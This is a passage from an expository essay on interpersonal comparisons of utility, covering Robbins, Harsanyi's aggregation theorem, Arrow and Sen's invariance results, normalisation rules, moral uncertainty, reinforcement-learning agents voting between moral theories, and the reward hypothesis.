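The premise concerns one person at different incomes, but the next line compares two people, and Robbins thought that nothing in economics justified that comparison. If we disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, we can ask him or watch what he chooses. If we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking them does not help, and testing their blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". In Robbins's example, a man from another civilisation claims that members of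 his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from an income as other people do, and we could be indignant but could not prove him wrong.

Robbins was happy to assume, for convenience, that people are equally capable of satisfaction, but he objected to calling this assumption science. He compared it to the legal assumption that people in similar situations are equally responsible. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most economists came to accept his position.

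### Unobservable, normative or meaningless

The objection can mean that nobody can observe another person's feelings, that comparing them is a value judgement, or that such comparisons are meaningless. People often treat these claims as the same, but none of them implies the others.

Jevons's point was about evidence. He allowed that one mind may really be more susceptible than another, as his remark about the thousandfold difference presupposes. He also compared the will to a pendulum, whose swings let us measure gravity although nobody can observe it directly. But Ann's decisions show only how her own feelings compare with each other.

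Robbins called comparisons between people "essentially normative", but a lack of evidence for them would not make them so. Nobody will ever know whether an even number of birds flew over London on the day the Great Fire began, but a guess about it is not a value judgement. Robbins reached his conclusion by describing the comparison as one about whose preference has more "importance", which is an ethical question. How much satisfaction each person gets seems to be a different question, because we can believe that a bully enjoys himself more than his victim suffers and still give his enjoyment no weight. Davis, in *Interpretation of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, takes the intermediate position that comparisons are both descriptive and value-laden, as calling someone "healthy" perhaps is.

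Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". Economists often attribute this view to Robbins too, but Mises Wire acknowledges that he did not call such comparisons meaningless in his 1938 comment on the subject. In that comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Robbins (1997) describes the practical implications of his disagreement with a fellow economist as very slender.

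In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) defines a comparison as meaningful if it stays true under every relabelling that leaves the recorded facts the same. "Ann gains more than Ben" fails this test when the facts consist of two separate sets of preferences, as the tripling showed. The claim that this comparison is meaningless is therefore correct relative to those facts, but more information about Ann and Ben might rule out some of the relabellings.

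### Giving away a concert ticket

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes someone who has a ticket to a Mozart concert, cannot go, and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Similarly, a judge deciding whether a drummer may practise at night weighs the drummer's loss against his neighbour's lost sleep. Governments make such comparisons on a larger scale. *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1989) points out that progressive taxation and national insurance became established practice while economists rejected comparisons of utility as unscientific.

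Robbins acknowledged that people compare satisfactions all the time. He thought that they do so differently in different times and places, and inferred that the comparisons are conventions. This inference is weak, since people have also disagreed about the age of the earth, which is not a matter of convention. Better evidence against him is that people revise their comparisons when they learn more. The owner of the ticket will change her mind if she hears that one friend sleeps through slow movements, and the judge will want to know whether the neighbour works early shifts. But they may only be revising their estimates of what these people prefer, and by how much compared with other things in their own lives. Robbins never doubted that people can learn such things.

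Harsanyi tried to say what such estimates are about. People's utilities differ, he thought, because their genes, education and experience differ, and psychological laws connect these causes with their effects. He wrote

U_i(A) = V(A_i, R_i),

where A_i stands for the resources that person i has in situation A, and R_i for the characteristics that shape i's tastes. The function V is the same for everyone. People know very little about V and so make mistakes, especially about those from other backgrounds, but a mistaken comparison is not a meaningless one. Harsanyi thought that the difficulty became serious only for unfamiliar pleasures, such as an esoteric kind of abstract art whose admirers may be deceiving themselves.

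If two people are alike in every relevant way and in the same position, his approach gives us good reason to think they are equally satisfied, since otherwise the same causes would have different effects. It is less helpful for comparing Ann and Ben, who are not alike, because a version of V that tripled the utilities of everyone with Ann's characteristics would predict exactly the same choices. We would need laws about something other than choice to rule out that version.

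The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that once we understand people, we have already begun to compare them. Gandjour (2024) explains in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* that Davidson thought we interpret other people's behaviour by projecting some of our mental states onto them. It would then be odd to claim to know what Ben wants while having no idea how his wants resemble ours. But we could interpret everything Ann does equally well if we assumed that all her desires were three times as strong.

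List accepts this and argues that comparison is possible anyway. He relies on W. V. Quine's claim that rival translation schemes can fit everything speakers of a language say and do. People still translate, because long-standing conventions give them a reason to use one scheme. Similarly, we could settle comparisons of utility by giving certain states of affairs, such as going hungry, the same moral significance for everyone. Or we could assume a fixed connection between utility and something observable, for example that similar cries express similar pains.

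This is a good reply to anyone who calls comparison impossible, but whoever gives it accepts most of what Robbins said. He too thought that comparisons rest partly on convention and that people could defend the convention on moral grounds. The man from the high caste has his own conventions. Translators with different conventions may get along well enough, but officials who compare people by different conventions will give the money to different people.

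### Which relabellings must not matter

In 1970, Amartya Sen made the dispute easier to handle by working out which comparisons each rule for social choice needs. In his framework, a profile contains one utility function for each person, and a rule turns every profile into a ranking of the options. An assumption about what we can measure and compare is represented by a set of allowed relabellings of the utility numbers. The rule must give the same ranking before and after any relabelling in the set, a condition called invariance. The more relabellings we allow, the less information the numbers carry, and the fewer rules satisfy invariance.

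In the table, u_i is person i's utility, and b and every b_i are positive.

| What we can compare | Allowed relabellings | Rules that remain under Arrow's other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Levels within each person | A different increasing function for each person | Only rules with a dictator |
| Levels and gaps within each person | a_i + b_i u_i | Only rules with a dictator |
| Levels between persons, but no gaps | The same increasing function for everyone | Priority to the worst off, among others |
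| Gaps between persons, but not levels | a_i + b u_i | The utilitarian sum, with or without weights |
| Levels and gaps between persons | a + b u_i | Sums, priority to the worst off, and mixtures such as the average plus the lowest level |

Suppose the council is now choosing between the court and a shared garden. The next table shows one profile and two ways of changing it.

| Utilities | Court (Ann, Ben) | Garden (Ann, Ben) | Larger sum | Better for the worst off |
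|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16, 0 | 9, 4 | Court, 16 to 13 | Garden, 4 to 0 |
| Square roots for both people | 4, 0 | 3, 2 | Garden, 5 to 4 | Garden, 2 to 0 |
| 10 added to Ben's | 16, 10 | 9, 14 | Court, 26 to 23 | Court, 10 to 9 |

Taking the square root of both people's numbers preserves every comparison of levels, so the garden is still better for the worst off, but the garden now has the larger sum instead of the court. If we add 10 to Ben's numbers, every gap is preserved and the court still has the larger sum, but we can no longer tell who is worst off. Harsanyi makes the same distinction between utilitarianism, which needs comparable differences, and an early version of John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the person with the lowest utility and so needs comparable levels.

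Harsanyi also shows that if each person's utilities have an interval scale and we can match levels between persons at two different points, we can compare gaps in utility between them as well. Similarly, once we know that 0 degrees Celsius is 32 Fahrenheit and 100 is 212, we can convert every other temperature and every difference.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked for a rule that meets the following conditions.

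- It gives a complete and transitive ranking of the options for every possible profile.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks that option higher.
- Its ranking of any two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
- It has no dictator, a person whose preference between any two options always prevails.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions if there are at least three options, the number of people is finite and at least two, and the utilities record only how each person ranks the options. One way to prove this is to look for decisive groups. A group is decisive if the rule ranks one option above another whenever all its members prefer it, whatever other people want.

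1. All the people together form a decisive group, because the rule follows unanimous preferences.
2. A group that gets its way on one pair of options against everyone else is decisive on every pair. Suppose it can get the court ranked above the garden. Let the members rank the court first, the garden second and the allotments third, and let everyone else put the garden first. The court then ranks above the garden, and the garden ranks above the allotments because everyone agrees on that. So the court ranks above the allotments, however the outsiders compare those two. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.
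3. Now divide a decisive group into Ann's friends and Ben's friends. Ann's friends rank court, garden, allotments. Ben's friends rank garden, allotments, court. Everyone outside the group ranks allotments, court, garden. The whole group prefers the garden to the allotments, so the garden ranks above the allotments. If the court also ranks above the allotments, Ann's friends have got their way alone. If it does not, the garden must rank above the court, and Ben's friends have got their way alone.
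4. So every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller one. If we keep dividing, we end with one person, who is a dictator.

Someone might hope to escape by recording how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Sen showed that this fails without comparisons between people. Ann's utilities for the court and the garden are 16 and 9. If we subtract 9 and divide by 7, they become 1 and 0. Any other pair of numbers with the court ahead, such as 1,000 and 2, can also become 1 and 0. So where only two options are in view, Ann's numbers record nothing except which one she prefers. A gap has a size only in relation to another of her gaps, which involves a third option, and Arrow's condition on pairs stops the rule from consulting it. The rule has only orders to work with, and the original proof applies. (Rules that stretch everyone's utilities to the same range give up the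 condition on pairs.)

### What comparable units and levels allow

Once units are comparable, adding meets all of Arrow's conditions. Replacing each u_i with a_i + b u_i, where b > 0, multiplies every option's total by b and adds the same constant, so the ranking of the options stays the same.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that the unweighted sum is the only such rule if it also treats people alike and always counts a gain for one person that leaves nobody worse off as an improvement. An example with two people shows why. Suppose the utilities are 16 for Ann and 0 for Ben with the court, and 9 and 7 with the garden. The court gives Ann 7 more and Ben 7 less. Since levels are not comparable, we may subtract 9 from both of Ann's numbers, which leaves 7 and 0 for the court and 0 and 7 for the garden. The plans are now mirror images, so a rule that treats Ann and Ben alike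 has to rank them as equal. Equal gains and losses therefore cancel out, and the court is better if Ann's gain is any larger than Ben's loss, which is the same as comparing sums.

Comparable levels permit a rule that gives priority to the worst off, because applying the same increasing function to everyone's level changes neither who is worst off under a plan nor which plan has the better-off worst-off person. They don't require such a rule, since they also permit one based only on the best off. In 1976 Peter Hammond proposed an equity condition that favours the worse off: if only two people disagree about two options, and one of them is worse off than the other under both, the option that person prefers ranks higher. If a rule meets this condition, treats people alike and counts every gain that leaves no one else worse off, it ranks options by how well off the worst-off person is and breaks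 ties by the next worst off.

We may also be able to compare units only roughly. Sen thought it hard to doubt that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained when Rome burned. He proposed using a range of weights and ranking one option above another if its sum is larger under all of them. In the original profile for the court and the garden, Ann loses 7 and Ben gains 4 if the garden is chosen over the court. If Ben's unit is worth between half and one and a half of Ann's, his gain is worth at most 6 of her units, so the court is better. If his unit might also be worth two of hers, his gain could exceed her loss, so the plans are unranked, like Nadia's careers.

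### Harsanyi's theorem

Comparable units make it possible to add, but they do not explain why the sum should determine what is best. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, supplied an argument based on risk. His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed population and has three premises, which Greaves states in terms of what is good for people:

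- For each person, the ranking of prospects as better or worse for that person meets the expected utility axioms.
- The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall also meets them.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking maximises the expected value of a weighted sum,

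W = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + … + w_n u_n,

in which the u_i are people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and the weights are all positive.

Adding follows from the premises, although none of them states it, as two coin tosses show. Let the overall value W be 0 if neither Ann nor Ben gets what they want, w_A if only Ann does, and w_B if only Ben does. One toss satisfies either Ann alone or Ben alone, and the other satisfies either both or neither. Each toss gives each person an expected utility of one half, so the tosses are equally good for both people and therefore equally good overall. The first has an overall value of ½w_A + ½w_B. The second has half the value of satisfying both, so satisfying both must be worth w_A + w_B.

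The general proof has the same two parts. If each person's expected utility is the same in two prospects, the prospects must have the same overall value, so overall value depends only on the list of those utilities. If we mix two prospects in some proportion, we also mix their lists and their overall values in that proportion. Overall value must therefore be a weighted sum of the utilities, possibly plus a constant.

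People who value equality have a reason to reject the third premise. They may prefer to toss the coin that satisfies both or neither, because then neither person can end up worse off than the other. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose that satisfying Ann alone is exactly as good overall as satisfying Ben alone. The axioms then imply that tossing a coin between them is no better than choosing Ann, but the toss seems fairer because it gives Ben a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can reasonably count having had a fair chance as part of what is good for Ben, but then we cannot work out Ben's utility from the final allocation alone.

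### What the sum adds up

Utilitarians want to add up wellbeing. Sen and Weymark question whether these utilities measure it, and the answer can change which policy comes out best. Take two people as cautious as Clara, for whom outcomes with 100, 49 and 0 units of good had utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. One policy gives 100 units of good to one of them and nothing to the other, while another gives each of them 49. The sums of good are 100 and 98, so a utilitarian who thinks these units measure wellbeing prefers the unequal policy. With equal weights, the sums of utilities are 1 and 1.4, so Harsanyi prefers the equal policy. If the units of good do measure wellbeing, his theorem supports prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off. For this reason, John Roemer accused him of confusing a mathematical sum with the substantive view of utilitarianism.

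Greaves calls Sen and Weymark's criticism of Harsanyi "a semantic storm in a teacup", and suggests that Harsanyi and Sen disagreed about what gives a concept a definite meaning. Harsanyi may have thought that a quantity is meaningful only if there is a procedure for measuring it, which gambles provide, while Sen was content with introspection. Greaves rejects both views in their pure forms.

The example supports her. Suppose the two cautious people can either have 49 units each for certain or share a coin toss that gives them both 100 or both nothing. If we accept their caution as a guide to what is good for them, each is better off with the certain 49, by 0.7 to 0.5. But the toss has the larger expected total of good, 100 against 98, so someone who maximised that total would overrule them both. Sen allowed social welfare to be a non-linear function of individual welfare, so he could avoid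 this result by adding the square roots of good. He would then rank these policies as Harsanyi does, and they would disagree only about whether to call the rule utilitarian.

### The missing weights

Greaves accepts a different criticism, that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism. Suppose an overall ranking gives Ann a weight of 3 and Ben a weight of 1. If we triple the numbers on Ann's utility scale and reduce her weight to 1, the ranking stays the same, but we can now describe it as an unweighted sum. Such rescaling works for any positive weights, so saying that the weights are equal means nothing until we have settled how large each person's unit is. The man in Robbins's example could give the utilities of his own caste ten times the weight and still satisfy all three of Harsanyi's premises.

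Some later versions of the theorem add an anonymity condition, which requires that swapping Ann's and Ben's utilities leave the overall ranking unchanged. This makes the weights equal, but it treats Ann and Ben fairly only if a unit on her scale is already as large as a unit on his. That assumption also matters for machine-learning papers such as *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), which cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify training a chatbot on the average utility of its users.

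Harsanyi held in 1955 that the weights could have an objective basis if people knew enough facts about one another, and would otherwise depend on personal value judgements. He also reached a sum by imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society and chooses accordingly. Rawls replied that such a person would give priority to the worst-off position, but an observer who maximises expected utility will add up people's utilities. To do this, she must first decide how much a tennis court would improve Ann's life compared with how much an allotment would improve Ben's. Two impartial observers could answer differently, and nothing Ann or Ben would choose for themselves could show which was right.

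## Ways of putting persons and moral theories on one scale

The council that was choosing between a tennis court and allotments now has four plans. Ann and Ben value them as follows.

| Plan | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis court | 1 | 0 |
| Shared garden | 0.1 | 1 |
| Allotments | 0 | 1 |
| Car park | 0 | 0 |

These numbers don't show how Ann's unit compares with Ben's, so to put Ann and Ben on one scale, the council has to choose r, the size of her unit measured in his. The court scores r and the garden scores 0.1r + 1, so the court is better if r is above about 1.11, and the garden is better below that. The allotments and the car park never win.

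### Preferring to be someone else

Harsanyi hoped to base such comparisons on what economists call extended preferences, which rank pairs that combine conditions of life with the characteristics of the person living in them. For example, Ann prefers the court to the garden, but she may also prefer being Ben, with Ben's tastes and a garden, to being herself with a car park. If Ann can rank gambles over such pairs, von Neumann and Morgenstern's method puts all the pairs on one scale. We can then find r by dividing the step from "Ann with a car park" to "Ann with a court" by the step from "Ben with a car park" to "Ben with a garden".

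Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that extended preferences make sense. We understand the claim that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, even though he will never have the choice. But Ben's extended preferences may give a different r. Harsanyi addressed this problem by arguing that everyone's extended preferences are fundamentally the same. He thought that once the descriptions of the lives include the causes of people's tastes, such as their education, nothing remains to make people rank those lives differently.

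In reply, *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (Broome, 1993) argues that a cause still shapes our preferences even when we also have preferences about it. Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's characteristics, than a financial adviser, with an adviser's characteristics, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference. He knows that he would care less about knowledge as an adviser, but he has to compare the two lives using his current values.

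He also shows the mistake in symbols. Suppose people's preferences between comfort, c, and excitement, e, depend on their age, t, so that

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from 3.85 at age 40 to 3.93 at age 60 (using natural logarithms), as if growing older were an improvement. But dividing U by t/100 gives

V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e,

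which ranks combinations of comfort and excitement in the same way at every age. V falls from 9.63 to 6.55. Neither function tells us whether it is better to be 40 or 60, because age only determines which preferences a person has. In the same way, psychological laws that predict what Ann and Ben each prefer do not tell us which of them is better off.

Broome finds a second argument mixed in with Harsanyi's, and he accepts it. If Broome took on all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of Broome would be left, so how good this would be for him is how good Ben's life is for Ben. In that case, whether Ben's life is better than Ann's can hardly depend on what Broome prefers. Rational, well-informed people might still agree on which life is better if there were a fact for them to recognise, but Broome doubts that there is one for every pair of lives.

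Greaves and Lederman consider ways to repair the theory. We could say that one person's life is better than another's only if all rational, informed people prefer it. But then a single such person who thought education was harmful would prevent us from saying that someone with more education is better off than someone whose life is otherwise the same. We could instead count people as rational only if their preferences match the facts about who is better off, but then explaining those facts by people's preferences would be circular. We could also combine people's differing extended preferences by some rule. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2017) find that this raises a problem like Arrow's again, and they recommend rules that give up his condition on pairs.

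### Equal ranges and equal variances

The simplest rule assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best. That makes r equal to 1, so the garden wins by 1.1 to 1. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, used this rule to attack the theory that wellbeing is getting what one prefers. Weintraub summarises Hausman's argument in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*. On that summary, giving everyone the same range is the only way to compare preferences, the resulting comparisons are unfair, and a theory of wellbeing that permits no acceptable comparisons is untenable.

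Someone might object to equal ranges by imagining a man whose illness leaves him almost unmoved by anything, so that the best life he could have feels only slightly better than the worst. The rule counts the difference between those two lives as equal to another person's step from misery to joy. A preference theorist can't reply that the man's feelings vary less, because on this theory wellbeing does not depend on feelings. Weintraub rejects Hausman's first claim and thinks that Hausman's third, if correct, would also undermine other plausible views of what is good for people.

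The first claim looks wrong, since several other proposed rules use only the preferences themselves. Greaves and Lederman describe one that counts positions in each person's ranking. The court is two places above the bottom of Ann's ranking, and the garden is one place above the bottom of each person's ranking, so the two plans tie. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) discusses six rules that make some statistic of everyone's utilities equal. These rules give different values of r for Ann and Ben.

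| What the rule makes equal | r | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average option to the best | 0.69 | Garden |
| Distance from the worst option to the best (range) | 1 | Garden |
| Variance | 1.19 | Court |
| Average difference between two options | 1.29 | Court |
| Average distance from the median option | 1.82 | Court |
| Distance from the worst option to the average | 1.82 | Court |

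We make the variances equal by dividing each person's values by their standard deviation, which is about 0.42 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. The court then scores 1/0.42, or about 2.38. The garden scores 0.24 for Ann and 2 for Ben, a total of 2.24. Ann gains from this rule because three of her four values lie close together, which makes her standard deviation small.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer equal variance because they think it gives everyone "equal say". A person who gave all four plans the same number would have no influence on the result, so we can measure Ann's influence by how far her list of numbers is from the nearest list of four equal ones. If we treat the lists as points in space, the straight-line distance between them is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. But with other measures of distance, the same argument supports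 equal ranges or equal average distances from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find straight-line distance the most natural mathematically, but admit that this alone is not enough to justify choosing it. Their second argument, based on voting power, supports equal variance if we consider how much each decision matters to a voter as well as how often their vote is decisive.

Equal variance makes the result depend on the car park, even though nobody wants it. If the council drops it from the list, the standard deviations become 0.45 and 0.47, and the garden wins by 2.34 to 2.22. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would avoid this by calculating the variance over everything a person might ever have to choose between, weighted by how likely each choice was before any evidence came in. They concede that hardly anyone could do this in practice, but say they are looking for a standard of correctness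 rather than a procedure.

The council's decision therefore depends on which rule it uses, and Ann's and Ben's preferences give no reason to choose one rule over another. The choice needs a moral defence, which depends on what the council is trying to do. Equal say is a reasonable aim if the council wants to stop a few people with very strong preferences from deciding everything. But equal variance is a poor guide to doing the most good, because it scales up the utilities of someone who cares little about any of the plans until they count as much as everyone else's.

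### Noticeable steps, money and lists of goods

A rule based on Edgeworth's unit, the smallest difference a person can notice, would not depend on which plans the council lists. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that we can find this unit from people's choices alone. A coffee drinker may be unable to taste one extra grain of sugar, or the next one, and still notice a hundred. So, contrary to what economists usually assume, someone can be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but not between A and C. Her choices therefore show how large a difference must be before she notices it. In an earlier draft, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), each person's weight is the inverse of their just noticeable difference, so someone who notices smaller differences counts for more.

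If Ann can notice 20 steps between the car park and the court, and Ben can notice 10 between the car park and the garden, r is 2 and the method favours the court. Ng and Singer (1990), in *An argument for utilitarianism*, defend adding up utilities in such units, and Yew-Kwang Ng had argued for this since 1975. The method has a problem when people differ in how finely they discriminate. If Ben's senses dulled with age and he noticed only half as many steps, the method would give his preference for the garden half as much weight, even though he would still give up just as much of everything else he enjoys for it.

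Money is easier to count. If Ann would pay £600 to have the court instead of the car park, and Ben would pay £300 to have the garden instead, r is again 2. But suppose Ann earns £200,000 a year and Ben £20,000. If a pound is worth less to someone in proportion to how much they earn, Ben's £300 represents five times as much wellbeing as Ann's £600, so r is 0.2 and the garden wins easily. Some economists claim to avoid comparing people by asking only whether the winners could compensate the losers. Greaves and Lederman point out that this in effect assumes an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, which they call highly implausible. *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) discusses weights intended to correct for differences in what income does for people. Such weights improve on raw willingness to pay, but we can't choose them without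 first comparing what a pound does for Ann with what it does for Ben.

Another approach is to list the things that are good for anyone, such as health, friendship and understanding, and compare how much of them people have. This explains comparisons that hardly anyone doubts, such as Greaves and Lederman's example that they are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was. It is harder to apply to the council's plot. If playing tennis would improve Ben's health as much as Ann's, the court may count as equally good for both, although Ben has no wish to play. Someone also has to decide how much health is worth a friendship, and Broome doubts that any objective scale always gives the answer.

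Preference theorists could instead treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people, as when we say that a girl wants another scoop of ice cream more than her brother does. Greaves and Lederman think that this approach deserves more attention. It would give r a correct value, but we would still need a way to find that value.

### Weighing moral theories

The same problem arises for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, develop an approach that treats this uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, we multiply its choice-worthiness on each theory (the strength of the reasons for choosing it) by our credence, or degree of belief, in that theory, and add the results. The theories need a common unit for the same reason Ann and Ben did.

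Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism by the average. If a policy would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population, the total would double, so rejecting the policy is wrong on the total view and adopting it is wrong on the average view. Neither theory determines which wrong is greater. If we assume that the stakes are equal on both views in a world with one person, then in a world of billions they are so much higher on the total view that it settles almost every question about population, even for someone nearly certain of the average view. If we instead set the stakes equal in a world of 10^100 people, the average view settles almost every such question.

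Some pairs of theories are easier to compare because they share principles. Two versions of utilitarianism that agree about human beings and differ only about fish could use a benefit to a human as their common unit. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, proposes looking for classes of theories that share enough principles to be compared this way. This would not cover pairs that share too little, such as utilitarianism and a theory on which lying is always wrong.

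Equal ranges give strange results for such a pair. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that forbids all lies. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the second theory as those ten billion lives are on the first. At 1% credence, the lie counts as much as a hundred million lives of agony, so Sophie must tell the truth. Equal variance makes the second theory count for less. That theory puts almost every option at one of two extremes, so its variance is large for its range and the rule shrinks its numbers. The rule stretches the utilitarian scale because most options lie near its middle.

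One can object that fairness is owed to people like Ann, who can complain if the council ignores her, and not to theories like Kantianism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether we can learn anything from equal say about how theories really compare. They have a better reason than fairness for using it, which is to prevent a theory that hardly anyone believes from determining every choice just because its stakes are enormous.

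For theories that only rank options, MacAskill proposed a voting method, the Borda rule, which scores an option by how many others it beats. Tarsney (2019) objects that this treats places in a ranking as if they were amounts, and that the result can depend on how we divide up the options. If we count "give by cheque" and "give by card" separately, every option that beats giving gains a point. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that over a series of decisions, both the Borda rule and equal variance can recommend choices that are worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds at all credible.

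### Trolley problems for reinforcement learning

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents to act under two moral theories at once. The agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit X people. In the classic version, the agent can divert the trolley onto a track where it will hit one person. In a second version, that track has two people on it, but the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. In a third, the agent must lie to a guard before it can reach the man, and a fourth adds a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people.

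Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the theories as short lists of numbers. In the classic version, utilitarianism gives −1 for each person harmed. Deontology, which judges acts by rules, gives −1 for diverting the trolley and 0 for doing nothing. Suppose X is 5, so that doing nothing harms five people and diverting harms one, and each theory has a credence of one half. If we weight the numbers by credence and add them, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −2.5, so the agent should divert the trolley. If we write the deontological penalty as −10 instead, diverting scores −5.5, and the agent should do nothing. Yet −1 and −10 represent the same deontological preferences. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tried two voting rules whose results do not depend on which number we use.

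Nash voting trains a separate neural network for each theory to vote for or against actions in the way that gets the best results according to that theory. Each network has the same budget of votes for a whole episode. The program multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

Variance voting does not let the networks vote tactically. In each situation s, the agent takes the action a with the largest value of

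Σ C_i (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i,

where C_i is the credence in theory i, and Q_i(s, a) is the total that the theory expects to follow from the action. Here μ_i(s) is the average of Q_i over the available actions. The last term, σ_i, is the square root of the theory's variance, averaged over all the situations the agent meets.

| Version | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Divert to one person, or do nothing | The theory with more credence wins, whatever X is | Diverts more readily as X rises |
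| Push, divert to two people, or do nothing | Pushes or does nothing | Often diverts if the credences are close |
| Divert to one person, do nothing, or doomsday | Not affected by the extra action | Often does nothing where it would have diverted without the extra action |

Nash voting ignored the stakes in the first version because each network cast all its votes for its highest-scoring action, even when the scores were close. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and the number of people threatened by the second was not given in advance, the networks saved some votes if the first threatened only a few. In the second version, diverting the trolley is a compromise that scores −2 for utilitarianism and −1 for deontology, while pushing scores −1 and −4, and doing nothing scores −X and 0. Under Nash voting, the agent almost never took the compromise unless the networks had trained without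 information about which theory they would face.

Variance voting failed in the doomsday version for the same reason that the car park affected Ann and Ben. Neither theory ever favours doomsday, but its score is −300 under utilitarianism and only −10 under deontology. It therefore increases the utilitarian variance more, which weakens the utilitarian vote on everything else. Removing actions that no theory favours would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman note that the problem would return with a third theory that favoured doomsday, even one with a tiny credence.

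The guard creates a problem that philosophers can overlook when they discuss single choices. With Q-learning, a standard learning method, the agent often lied to the guard and then did not push the man. This is worse than doing nothing according to the deontological theory and no better according to the utilitarian one. The utilitarian theory's vote for the lie assumed that it would also control the next step, but the deontological theory outvoted it there. Ecoffet and Lehman largely removed the problem by having each theory learn from the actions the agent actually took next.

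They do not recommend either rule for every purpose. They think impossibility results like Arrow's leave a range of imperfect methods, and that the best one may depend on the theories and the situation. Their evidence comes from one training run for each variant, in tiny worlds where the program already has information on who has been harmed and whether the agent caused it. They also mention asking people what an agent should do when it is unsure between theories, and inferring a common scale from their answers instead.

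## Which moral orderings can be written as summed reward

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote two moral theories as short lists of penalties. Whether a designer can always do this depends on the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that an agent receives. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, traces the hypothesis to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004.

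The hypothesis is trivially true on one reading. If a designer already knows what the machine should do in every state, the reward can be 1 for doing it and −1 for anything else. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point this out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, but they want rewards that also reflect how good the other actions are. A machine that learns imperfectly needs this. If it is going to break a promise, it should break a minor one rather than a serious one, but the simple reward is −1 in both cases.

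### A condition on time

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from preferences between lotteries over histories, which are finite sequences of what an agent observes and does. If these preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, every history has a utility. A designer could then reward each event by how much it adds to the utility of the history so far. These rewards would sum to the right total, but the reward for an event would depend on everything before it, so computing it would require a complete memory of the history. Bowling and colleagues therefore ask when the reward can depend on the latest event alone.

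A further condition, temporal γ-indifference, limits how preferences between two futures can change when the same event is placed before both. Suppose Ana is ill, and recovering has a utility of 8 while staying ill has a utility of 2. A week's delay before both futures may be bad in itself, which lowers both utilities by the same amount. It may also shrink the difference between them, but it must multiply the difference between any two futures by the same factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, the difference of 6 becomes 3, and a difference of 20 between two other futures becomes 10. Other kinds of event can have different factors.

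Bowling and colleagues state this using gambles instead of utilities. If γ is 1, a coin toss between "delay, then recovery" and "illness with no delay" must be exactly as good as a toss between "delay, then illness" and "recovery with no delay". The two tosses give the same chances of recovery and of delay, and differ only in which outcome the delay comes before. If γ is below 1, the two outcomes of each gamble have unequal chances.

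According to their theorem, preferences meet all five conditions exactly when every event t has a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that, for any later history h,

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

and one lottery is better than another when its expected utility is higher. The empty history has utility 0, so only the unit of reward is arbitrary.

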